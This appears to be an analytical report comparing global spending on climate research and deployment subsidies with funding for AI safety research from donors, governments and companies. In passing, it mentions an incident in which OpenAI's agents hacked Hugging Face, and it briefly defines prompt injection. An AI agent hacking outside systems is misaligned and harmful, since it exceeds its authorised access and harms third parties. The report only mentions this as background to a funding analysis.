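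Climate research received 2.38% of all the grant money from 1990 to 2018 on the narrow search and 4.59% on the broad one. Averaging the two searches, Overland and Sovacool estimated climate research funding at $40 billion for natural and technical sciences and $4.6 billion for social sciences and humanities. Together, that is about $1.5 billion a year over 29 years. The published shares imply about $1.1 billion a year on the narrow search and $2.0 billion on the broad one.

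The true total is certainly higher. The database covers only competitive grants, while China, France and Germany distribute much of their research money directly to institutions. It also leaves out companies' own research. An average that starts in 1990 understates current spending if funding has grown since then.

Overland and Sovacool are social scientists who openly said they wanted more money for social science. This matters little for the overall total, but one of their main findings calls for caution. They report that only 0.12% of research funding, or $393 million, went to social science on cutting emissions, yet $393 million would be only about 0.03% of the total. The figures differ possibly because the $393 million covers just the 1,500 grants they read individually to see which ones dealt with cutting emissions.

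Sovacool and colleagues later tried to build a better dataset from the records of 154 research funders. They found 114,201 possible projects on climate and energy, but more than half were duplicates, had no budget or lacked basic information. They emailed the lead researchers on the remaining 45,200 but could not reach 45% of them, because the contact details were out of date or the researchers had died. They then asked 1,500 of the rest to fill in a questionnaire, and about 1,000 did. One lead researcher replied, "I have no idea how much money came to us."

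The final sample of 1,000 projects had budgets totaling $2.27 billion, but it covers three decades and only records available in English, so it can't provide a world total either. The paper also says that the 154 funders provided about $1.5 trillion for climate and energy topics. This seems to be a mistake, because it cites the 2020 study, whose $1.3 trillion covered research on every subject. Using the $1.5 trillion figure would greatly overstate funding for public climate research.

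### A low, a middle and a high figure

| | Amount per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About $1.5 billion | Competitive research grants that mention climate-related terms in the title or summary, averaged over 1990–2018 and over the narrow and broad searches |
| Middle | About $43 billion | Public spending worldwide on low-emissions energy research, including nuclear power, demonstration and state-owned companies |
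| High | About $215 billion | All public and company energy research worldwide, including fossil fuels and demonstration |

The low figure is useful only as a minimum, because the US government alone proposed to spend nearly twice as much on climate science in 2017.

The high figure for climate research includes an oil company's research on drilling and two-fifths of carmakers' research spending. It would be about $130 billion without the carmakers. Including all the venture capital would make it $242 billion, though some of that capital pays for factories.

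The middle figure is the best default for comparing research budgets. It counts money that governments spend on developing low-carbon energy, whatever their reasons, and it doesn't depend on guesses about carmakers. Removing both nuclear power and demonstration projects would lower it to roughly $26 billion, and adding climate science at the US ratio would raise it to about $56 billion. Including farming and adaptation research would add an unknown amount.

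The middle figure equals about 2% of the $2 trillion in climate finance, and even the high figure equals about 11%. Critics are therefore right that the world spends far less on climate research than on deployment.

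## Who funds AI safety and how much of it is research

The second premise of the critics' reply is that AI safety spending is almost entirely research. Most grants from private donors pay for research, if tests of AI models count as research, but some of the money goes to training, journalism and elections. AI companies may spend as much on safety research as all the donors together, but they rarely publish the amount.

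### Grants from private donors

In mid-2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compiled a digest of eleven AI safety funders. The funders gave about $0.55 billion in 2025, and the writer expected them to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
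| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funders | about 20 | at least 30 |
| **Total** | **about 550** | **about 1,800** |

Coefficient Giving provided almost three-quarters of the 2025 total. Most of the money Longview Philanthropy directs comes from wealthy donors who follow its grant recommendations. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

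Many of these figures are guesses. The writer estimated Longview's full-year figure by doubling the $177 million rise in a running total on its website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and the writer counted a quarter of that as AI safety funding. But the foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so the amount for severe AI risks could be much lower.

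The digest also counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving, for example, donates to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. The writer thinks these overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving comes from the public grants of two of its funds, one for advanced AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. The figure could be too high because the second fund also covers risks other than AI, or too low because it leaves out grants that the organisation doesn't publish.

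Coefficient Giving has since published its own figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organisations, but may leave out some policy work. Using Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure would lower the digest's total to about $0.5 billion.

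An earlier estimate from Coefficient Giving suggests a larger field, with climate philanthropy at roughly 20 times AI safety philanthropy. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a total of $550 million for 2025 because Coefficient Giving had doubled its own grants by then. Either the digest misses some large donors or the earlier estimate used a broader definition. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, provides only a rough check, estimating in March 2026 that 30 to 60 grantmakers were directing "hundreds of millions of dollars a year" and would soon direct more than $1 billion.

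Counting commitments also overstates current spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Counting both grants in full adds $138 million to the 2026 total, although the two organisations would spend only about $58 million a year. CPI's $2 trillion figure for climate finance also includes commitments, but the distortion is worse for AI safety because its commitments are growing so fast.

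AI safety funding has grown so quickly that a comparison using figures from two years ago is out of date. The Centre for Effective Altruism put AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours found about $40 million from effective altruist donors in 2019. The digest's total for 2025 is about 60 times the 2017 figure, and Coefficient Giving's own commitments are on course to grow sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

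### What Anthropic's share listing changes

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The listing could eventually bring AI safety far more money than its current donors give, but little will arrive in 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees also want to donate, and the company matches their gifts of shares, but they can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

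Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth about $75 billion. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found that the company had said little about which organisations the fund would support. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving.

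Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Even a small part would be large by the field's standards. If the founders gave their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and a tenth went to AI safety (the period and the share are invented), the field would receive $560 million a year, about what all eleven funders gave in 2025.

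Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. As Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that projection assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, so money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. A fall in AI share prices could shrink the field's budget as quickly as the listings expand it.

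One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum worries that new donors from Anthropic will favour technical research over activism against AI companies. If they do, research will make up a larger share of AI safety spending.

### Government programmes

Governments spend less than private donors do, and much of their money pays for testing. No official total exists. An unofficial dataset of AI safety funding, which runs to June 2026, lists these sums:

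| Programme | Total, $ million | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, including its research fund | 159 | Testing and research grants |
| Safeguarded AI, from the UK research agency ARIA | 74 | Research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 36.5 | Testing |
| US National Science Foundation | 20 | Research grants |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 19.7 | Testing |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10 | Testing |
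| DARPA, the US military research agency | 10 | Research |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 | Testing |
| **Total** | **339** | |

Governments announced most of these sums for several years at a time, so they can't be read as annual budgets. The British figure, for example, includes £100 million from 2023. Spread evenly over four years (a period chosen only for illustration), the $339 million comes to about $85 million a year, or 15% of what private donors gave in 2025.

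The dataset's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 no longer looks right. The dataset lists about $28 million from Coefficient Giving for technical safety in 2024, whereas the organisation's own total for safety, security and fieldbuilding that year is $168 million. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 alone exceed all the government money in the table.

The clearest example of government spending on research is the Alignment Project, a British fund for work on making AI systems follow human intent and remain under human control. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since announced the first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million, or about $35 million. Some of the money comes from outside government, since the fund's backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt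 Sciences. Similarly, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million for the US National Science Foundation's programme. Adding government totals to donors' totals therefore counts some money twice.

The Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and the two American research programmes make up about two-fifths of the government total. Most of the rest funds institutes that test models, and testing is only partly research. In April 2026, the British institute reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack. An OpenAI model completed it about two weeks later. As with Cybench, creating the test counts as R&D, but running it on each new model probably doesn't.

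### What AI companies spend on their own research

Companies announce their grants to outside researchers more readily than their internal budgets. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project and says the company invests "heavily" in its own safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also support a joint AI Safety Fund, which awarded $9.2 million in two rounds in 2024 and 2025. These sums are very small for companies of this size and are a poor guide to their internal spending.

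The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cover safety mainly by describing the company's legal structure, which doesn't show how much it spends on safety research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

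In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. If so, a company that spends a lot on safety may have reasons to keep quiet about it with investors.

Promises of resources are not much more reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team working on how to control very capable AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

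Outsiders have to estimate how much AI companies spend on safety. One published estimate, based on data from around 2023, put the combined total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of each company's safety team by the cost of an employee, set at about twice the salary to allow for computing, office space and other expenses.

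That estimate is far too low for 2026. It was based on 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees working on safety, at about $600,000 each. Pollard puts the company's staff at 5,300. If the share working on safety has stayed the same, the same method now gives 320 to 1,290 people, costing roughly $190 million to $780 million a year for Anthropic alone. The share may well have fallen as the company hired more sales and support staff. But salaries have probably risen, and a fixed cost per employee accounts poorly for expensive computing.

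Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the company spent 1% of its revenue on safety research (a hypothetical share), it would spend about $670 million a year at that rate, more than all eleven funders combined gave in 2025.

The usual totals may leave out the largest part of the world's AI safety research. Estimates of company spending don't help much in testing the critics' premise, though, because they count only research teams and would show only research even if the companies spent just as much on safeguards.

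### Sorting grants by activity

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is also the simplest case of a research grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a new organisation that will look for more rigorous ways to make AI systems safe, or for evidence of why doing so is hard. The grant will pay for researchers, engineers, operations staff and computing power, including the use of AI models to automate part of the reasoning. A small part will fund grants to other groups. Of the total, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs.

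Election spending is just as clearly not research. In the United States, groups called super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe several that support candidates who favour AI regulation. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting the Californian candidate Scott Wiener. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by a rival group that opposes AI regulation.

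The few recent payments counted here total about $8 million, and the season's full total was certainly higher. The digest covers grantmakers, so it doesn't count this money. If AI safety spending is defined to include policy work, leaving this money out is hard to justify.

Other large grants fall between these two cases:

- Redwood Research mainly does technical research, though its chief scientist also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. (Stan gives the size of its grant as $36 million, which may be one year's share of the $70 million.)
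- Epoch AI builds tests of AI systems, collects data on the industry and studies the economics of AI. The table below counts all of this as evaluation, which is generous, because economic research doesn't evaluate a model.
- The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its purpose is research, but part of the job is recruitment.
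- FAR.AI, a research organisation, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the money will expand both its research and its fieldbuilding.
- A programme called ARENA teaches engineering skills to people who want to work on AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2025.
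- A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend $10 million on news coverage of AI, as Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports. Independent journalism isn't advocacy, but it isn't scientific research either.

| Recipient or programme | $ million | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | Technical research |
| Redwood Research | 70 | Technical research |
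| Epoch AI | 68 | Evaluation |
| Alignment Project | 35 | Technical research |
| FAR.AI | 30 | Research and training, split unknown |
| Tsimerman's institute | 10 | Technical research |
| Journalism | 10 | Advocacy and communication |
| Super PACs | 8 | Advocacy and communication |
| ARENA | 1 | Training |
| **Total** | **392** | |

Technical research makes up 70% of this sample. Adding evaluation raises the share to 88%, and adding all of FAR.AI's money raises it to 95%. A critic who calls this funding "almost entirely research" therefore has to count evaluation and all of the mixed grants as research.

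The Resolution grant has a big effect on the result. Without it, technical research falls to 50% of the sample, and technical research and evaluation together fall to 79%.

The sample probably overstates the research share, because it consists mainly of large, publicised grants. The digest lists 226 grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, so most of its grants are closer in size to ARENA's than to Resolution's. The sample also contains no policy grants, although Coefficient Giving has a team working on AI policy in Washington. If the missing grants added a hypothetical $100 million for policy and training, technical research would fall to 56% of the total, and research and evaluation combined to 70%.

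Older grants support this suspicion. The dataset used for government money lists $764 million of individual grants since 2005, and fieldbuilding is the largest category at $326 million, or 43%. But the compiler counted the British government's £100 million as fieldbuilding, even though the resulting institute tests models and funds research. Moving that money to another category would reduce the fieldbuilding share to about 26%.

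If research accounts for 70% to 88% of the digest's totals, donors' spending on AI safety research would be about $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion in 2026. Both ranges are more likely to be too high than too low. The critics' premise is therefore somewhat exaggerated, but this does little to weaken their argument. Counting only research might cut the AI figure by a third, whereas it cuts the climate figure almost fifty-fold.

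### Research that is hard to classify

The totals also depend on which research counts as AI safety. Funders usually decide by the purpose of the research. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research is based on the concern that very capable AI systems could be misaligned, meaning they might pursue the wrong goals. Judging by purpose works well for a specialist nonprofit, but much less well for a company that sells the systems it studies.

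Anthropic studies how to make models follow human intentions (alignment) and why models produce the answers they do (interpretability). A Fortune profile of its chief executive discusses this work under the heading "Safety leads to sales", because business customers also want models that follow instructions. The same experiment can reduce a severe risk and improve a product, and a company doesn't need to record which purpose it was funding.

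The total for AI safety research depends partly on which work counts as safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017, and it later became a standard way to train commercial chatbots. A keyword search for papers on this and related methods found 25 in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most people would call the early work safety research, but counting all the later work too would add much of the industry's ordinary product development to the total.

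Spending on AI safety research should be counted the same way as spending on climate research. The $43 billion for public low-carbon energy research includes projects regardless of motive, so a comparable AI figure would include research that makes models more controllable, even when a company does it to win customers. That could add a great deal to the AI total, though nobody has published a figure for how much.

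Most research on bias and privacy falls outside the definition. It addresses real harms, but an unfair credit-scoring program, for example, is not a severe risk from advanced AI. However, a technique for detecting hidden bias in a model might also detect a hidden goal, so a study of that technique could reasonably count. Estimates for universities depend heavily on which work is included. One forum writer estimated academic spending on AI safety in 2023, excluding National Science Foundation money, at between $220,000 and $64 million. The low figure covers only academics linked to effective altruism, and the high one includes others whose work is relevant.

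Security research covers several kinds of work. Preventing criminals or foreign governments from stealing a powerful model reduces a severe risk, as does finding out whether a model can carry out a major cyberattack. Protecting a company's customer-service chatbot from "prompt injection", in which instructions hidden in a text trick a model into misbehaving, is mostly ordinary product security, although the same weakness could be dangerous in a more capable system. The British and American governments made this distinction harder to see in 2025, when both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

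Investors have put about $268 million into start-ups in AI security and interpretability, according to the same unofficial dataset. Protect AI, a security company, received $108.5 million, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, received $50 million. Some of this money pays for research and some for selling finished products. Investors expect a return on it, as they do on most of the $2 trillion in climate finance, so it fits better in a comparison of finance flows than in one of research budgets.

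## Climate deployment subsidies that a research-only comparison omits

Comparing only research budgets leaves out almost all of the $2 trillion in climate finance. Some of that money was spent only because governments made clean equipment cheaper to buy, more profitable to run, or compulsory.

Deployment subsidies have produced the kind of progress in solar power that people expect from research. By one detailed estimate, policies that created a market for solar panels account for a third to 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. In 2025, deployment subsidies came to perhaps $180 billion to $260 billion in ten large countries, four to six times the world's public spending on low-emissions energy research.

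### How governments subsidise deployment

A *feed-in tariff* guarantees the owner of a solar farm a price for its electricity. Governments set this price when the owner invests, regardless of what electricity from other sources costs (Gerarden 2022, *Demanding Innovation*). With a hypothetical tariff of $200 per megawatt-hour and market price of $50, the subsidy is $150 per megawatt-hour. Electricity customers often pay for the subsidy through a surcharge on their bills.

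A *tax credit* for clean equipment lowers the buyer's tax bill, at the expense of other taxpayers. The main US credit for solar power covered 30% of the upfront cost in the years that Gerarden studied, so a household that spent $20,000 on a solar system paid $6,000 less in tax.

In an auction, developers compete to supply clean electricity at the lowest price, so the government doesn't have to guess how much support they need. The winners often get a "contract for difference". A developer with a contract price of $70 receives $20 when the market price is $50 and pays back $20 when the market price is $90. The cost of these contracts can therefore vary widely with the market price. Daunit, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *State of Energy Policy 2026*, a report for the IEA, show that British contracts paid out $2.9 billion in 2020 but brought in a net $440 million in 2022, when electricity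 prices were high.

A *purchase mandate* requires electricity companies to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources. The companies pass any extra cost on to their customers, so the policy may never appear in a government budget.

All four policies pay for existing technology, but they are still deliberate efforts. A surcharge makes customers pay more for the same electricity.

Many of these subsidies look like poor value if judged only by the emissions they cut at the time. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2013 OECD finding that feed-in tariffs were among the most expensive ways to reduce emissions. Gerarden describes a consensus among economists that many solar incentives were larger than their immediate environmental benefits could justify. The case for the subsidies depends heavily on their effect on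 later prices.

### The learning curve

The cost of a new technology tends to fall as manufacturers make more of it. Economists describe this with a learning curve, also called an experience curve. The version in *FTT:Power* (2012), which presents a model of the world's power sector, is:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative output / initial output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the total produced so far, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) equals 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. Solar panels have followed roughly this curve since the 1970s.

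Suppose panels cost $10 a watt when manufacturers have made one gigawatt in total. The cost then falls as follows:

| Cumulative output, gigawatts | Cost per watt |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $8.00 |
| 4 | $6.40 |
| 8 | $5.12 |
| 16 | $4.10 |
| 32 | $3.28 |
| 64 | $2.62 |
| 1,024 | $1.07 |

Now suppose a rival source of electricity costs the equivalent of $4 a watt. Without a subsidy, nobody buys panels and their cost stays at $10. A government can pay the difference between the cost of panels and $4 until total output reaches about 17 gigawatts, when panels cost $4 a watt. The 16 gigawatts made along the way cost about $87 billion. Buyers pay $65 billion and the subsidy covers $22 billion.

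After that, panels sell without subsidies. By the time total output reaches 100 gigawatts, they cost $2.27 a watt, and the unsubsidised buyers have spent about $98 billion less than they would have on the rival source. Buyers in countries that never paid a subsidy get the same low price. *FTT:Power* compares this stage to an avalanche, because extra sales lower the cost, which brings more sales.

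This programme counts as zero if only research budgets are included and as $87 billion if full costs are. Of the three figures, the $22 billion subsidy best measures what people gave up to make solar power cheap.

The actual fall in cost was about as large as the one in the table. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar farms at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2024, down from roughly $410 in 2010. That is a fall of 89%, the same as ten doublings at 20% each would produce. The match is only rough, because the cost of solar electricity also depends on interest rates, installation and sunshine. Few people expected this fall, and by 2017 solar power already cost less than experts had once predicted for 2030.

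### Did deployment cause the fall?

A learning curve shows that costs fell as output rose, but not which caused the other, since lower prices also attract buyers. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) warned about using such curves in climate policy models, partly because a fitted curve can't separate the savings that deployment brings from savings that would have come anyway.

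This can mislead badly. Suppose university research alone cuts the cost of panels by 10% a year, and the lower prices attract enough buyers to raise cumulative output by 40% a year. Cumulative output then doubles about every two years, and the cost falls by almost 20% with each doubling. An analyst who fitted a learning curve to these figures would get nearly the same curve as in the table above, even though manufacturers had learned nothing from deployment.

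Researchers can reduce the problem by adding other causes to the equation. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites a three-factor model by Louwen and van Sark that lowered the estimated effect of learning by doing from 21% to 15.6% per doubling. Over ten doublings, the predicted fall in cost is then 82% instead of 91%, which makes the final cost nearly twice as high.

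Even a corrected curve assumes a single rate of learning for a whole technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that different parts get cheaper for different reasons. Battery packs come from factories that sell worldwide, so their cost falls wherever people install them, while some other savings depend on local experience.

#### Taking the solar panel apart

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) models the cost of a panel with an equation based on engineering quantities, such as its efficiency, the amount of silicon in it and the size of the factory, rather than with a learning curve. Using data for 1980, 2001 and 2012, it calculates how much each quantity contributed to the fall in cost from $29.07 to $1.08 a watt (in 2015 dollars).

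Better efficiency contributed the most, at 23%, followed by cheaper non-silicon materials, at 21%. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon, less silicon waste, thinner and larger wafers, larger factories and fewer faulty panels.

Kavlak and colleagues then linked each improvement to a broader cause. They classed changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line as R&D, and small gains from repeating routine work as learning by doing. On this basis, R&D accounted for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. Much of the remaining 12% came from the computer chip industry, which supplied solar manufacturers with rejected silicon for decades.

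The 59% includes research by companies, which had little reason to improve solar panels unless they expected to sell them, so it favours the critics less than it first seems to. Because the data can't separate private from public research, Kavlak and colleagues assumed that half of the R&D gains came from companies, in line with the companies' share of research spending. Adding that half to scale and learning by doing attributes about 60% of the fall to market-creating policy and about 30% to public research. If private research achieved nothing, which they considered unlikely, policy would still account for roughly a third.

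The 60% could be too high, because it credits policy with all of the solar market's growth, and people would have bought some panels without subsidies. But the figures for the whole period also understate how much deployment mattered later. Almost 90% of the fall, measured in dollars, came before 2001, when factories were still small. The typical factory made 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Between those years, under the same categories, R&D and economies of scale each account for a little under half of the fall. Market-creating policy accounts for about three-quarters of it, or just over half if private research contributed nothing.

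#### Removing the subsidies in a model

Gerarden studied the years after that, using a model of 15 companies that made about 70% of the world's conventional solar panels from 2010 to 2015. The companies competed in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world.

Gerarden estimated how subsidies affected sales in each market, and worked out each company's production costs from its market share, assuming that companies with lower costs sell more. Gerarden then measured how far costs fell when a company's panels converted more sunlight into electricity, and used the timing of these improvements to estimate what they cost the company to make. Gerarden used these estimates to model how companies and buyers would have behaved without the subsidies.

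In a model of the solar market, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity without subsidies if the technology had still developed as it did. They would have installed 78% less if companies had also had weaker incentives to innovate, so about a third of the subsidies' total effect came through innovation. German subsidies led to innovation that increased solar capacity, and 86% of that increase was outside Germany.

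These results depend on how much efficiency gains lowered production costs, which Gerarden could estimate only loosely. The gains explain between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs over the period. The effect of subsidies on sales is easier to believe because it shows up in the raw data. Japanese buyers bought few panels in 2010 and 2011, many more after the government introduced a feed-in tariff, and fewer again when it cut the tariff in 2015, even though panels were still getting cheaper.

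The results also reduce the main doubt about Kavlak and colleagues' 60% figure. If sales would have been 78% lower without subsidies, policy caused most of the market's growth, at least in those years.

#### Beyond solar panels

Grubb and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers on whether demand leads to energy innovation. Nearly all the patent studies found that higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies to build markets increased patenting. For almost every technology, costs fell as cumulative investment rose, even after researchers controlled for other factors.

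Patent studies don't show that the inventions made anything cheaper, and most learning-curve studies don't test whether deployment lowers costs or lower costs increase deployment. In an article for RenewEconomy, members of the review team acknowledged that few studies test this explicitly, but said that those few find a strong role for deployment. The review also left out studies that dealt only with public research, so it can't show whether a dollar of subsidy achieves more than a dollar of research.

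The review suggests why demand matters so much in energy. Software and drug companies typically spend 10% to 15% of their revenue on R&D, because a successful new product can earn them enormous profits. Energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1%. Electricity from a new kind of solar cell is the same product as electricity from coal, so a company that develops the cell can compete only on price, against rivals with decades of experience. A subsidised market gives companies a reason to develop such technologies despite this disadvantage.

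Solar installers also learn from experience. Bradt found that a 1% increase in a Californian installer's cumulative output cut its installation-specific costs by 0.7%, and that some of the learning spread to its competitors. Installers can't charge competitors for this learning, which is a standard economic argument for subsidy. But a Californian subsidy programme raised solar adoption by only 4%, far less than the effect Gerarden found for all the world's solar subsidies together.

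### Mature technologies, lost alternatives and mixed motives

The evidence is strongest for technologies that are young and come out of factories. It doesn't follow that every deployment subsidy produces innovation.

Subsidies produce less learning as a technology matures. On the learning curve above, the second gigawatt of panels cuts the cost by 20%, while the 1,001st cuts it by about 0.03% (though far more buyers benefit from the later cut). The average cost of solar electricity rose by 0.6% in 2024, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), and stayed level in 2025. The cost of building solar farms fell by more than 10% in 2024, but changes in financing, location and output cancelled the saving. Batteries are at an earlier stage, and Dardour and colleagues found that the installed cost of large battery systems fell by almost 30% in 2025.

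Grubb and colleagues distinguish large-scale deployment of a technology that can't yet compete without targeted support from the self-sustaining spread of one that can. Subsidies for the first resemble research spending because they are meant to lower the technology's cost. Once the technology can compete, a subsidy mostly pays for more of it and belongs with ordinary purchases, though it may still cut emissions.

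Annual subsidy totals mix the two kinds, and they also lag behind construction, because a solar farm built when panels were expensive may collect its feed-in tariff for many years. China paid $48 billion in renewable electricity subsidies in 2022 and $18 billion in 2024, after ending support for most new wind and solar farms in 2021 and 2022. Much of the 2024 money probably paid for panels that manufacturers had already learned from making.

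Some technologies don't get cheaper. The average cost of electricity from new hydropower plants has risen by 41% since 2010, and from geothermal plants by 53%. Builders have to adapt each dam or well to its site, so they gain less from repetition than solar panel factories do.

Rapid growth can also crowd out better ideas. China's government heavily subsidised solar manufacturers, a separate policy from subsidising buyers, though the two worked together. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar* (2020) argues that the resulting production surge made panels cheap but undermined promising alternative designs. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025), a preliminary draft based on companies' patents, also reports a negative effect from the Chinese competition that these subsidies encouraged. Kavlak and colleagues sensibly call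 for governments to fund research on other materials alongside subsidies for silicon panels, in case silicon runs out of room to improve.

Governments also subsidise clean technology for reasons unrelated to the climate. In 2025 their energy policies centred on the cost of living, industrial competitiveness and secure supply chains. China spent $21 billion helping people trade in old cars for low-emissions ones, which also gives its carmakers more customers.

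The estimate of $43 billion for low-emissions energy research includes spending regardless of motive, so a comparable subsidy figure should too.

### How much governments spend on deployment subsidies

No official statistic isolates deployment subsidies for clean technology. The closest is the IEA's estimate that governments spent about $405 billion on energy in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2019. According to Daunit and colleagues, the data come from more than 20,000 budget lines in ten countries, which account for about two-thirds of the world's government spending. The spending includes grants, tax credits and some loans, and much of it has little to do with clean technology.

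| Category | 2025, $ billion | Clean deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations, grids and storage | 135 | Mostly |
| Railways, urban transit and similar | 82 | Partly |
| Buildings | 56 | Mostly |
| Passenger cars | 40 | Yes |
| Industry | 26 | Partly, as it includes mining |
| Everything else, including help with bills, fuels and research | about 66 | Mostly not |
| **Total** | **405** | |

(The figure for "everything else" is the total minus the five published categories.)

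Help with energy bills is the easiest item to exclude. Governments spent $119 billion on it in 2022 and $101 billion in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up prices. This spending protected households from hardship, but it funded no construction and made burning gas cheaper. The IEA gives no separate amount for 2025, but it can't have exceeded the remaining $66 billion. That sum also covers emergency stocks of oil, gas and coal, so excluding it removes much of the fossil-fuel spending too, though a little may remain in the power category.

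Public transport is harder to classify, because railways cut emissions if people use them instead of cars, but governments build them mainly to move people around. Britain has spent about $60 billion on the High Speed Two railway since 2015, and few people would call that a climate subsidy. The estimates here leave transport out, which probably makes the total somewhat too low.

That leaves $257 billion for power, buildings, cars and industry. But $56 billion of this is for British contracts for difference, up from $3 billion the year before. The scheme had never paid out more than about $3 billion a year, so the increase looks more like an accounting entry for future payments than cash. Daunit and colleagues also report that the British government later cut its allocation for the scheme by 30%. IEA's *Corrigendum* (2026) changed the wording around the figure but not the figure. Replacing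 the $56 billion with $3 billion, and leaving out industry because of the mining, lowers the estimate to $178 billion.

A reasonable range for the ten countries is therefore $180 billion to $260 billion, or about a tenth of the $2 trillion in climate finance. This range leaves out all other countries, most local and regional governments, and support that customers pay for directly through their bills, but it includes loans that borrowers will repay and about $9 billion for nuclear power, which CPI's total excludes. Adding the subsidies to CPI's total, unlike adding them to a research budget, would count the same money twice.

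Announced funding is a poor measure of actual spending. Since 2022 Germany has allocated about $4.4 billion to one programme for cutting industrial emissions but has paid out only about $100 million. Governments have also earmarked close to $2 trillion for clean energy since 2020. This multi-year total of public money is easy to confuse with CPI's $2 trillion, which covers one year of public and private money.

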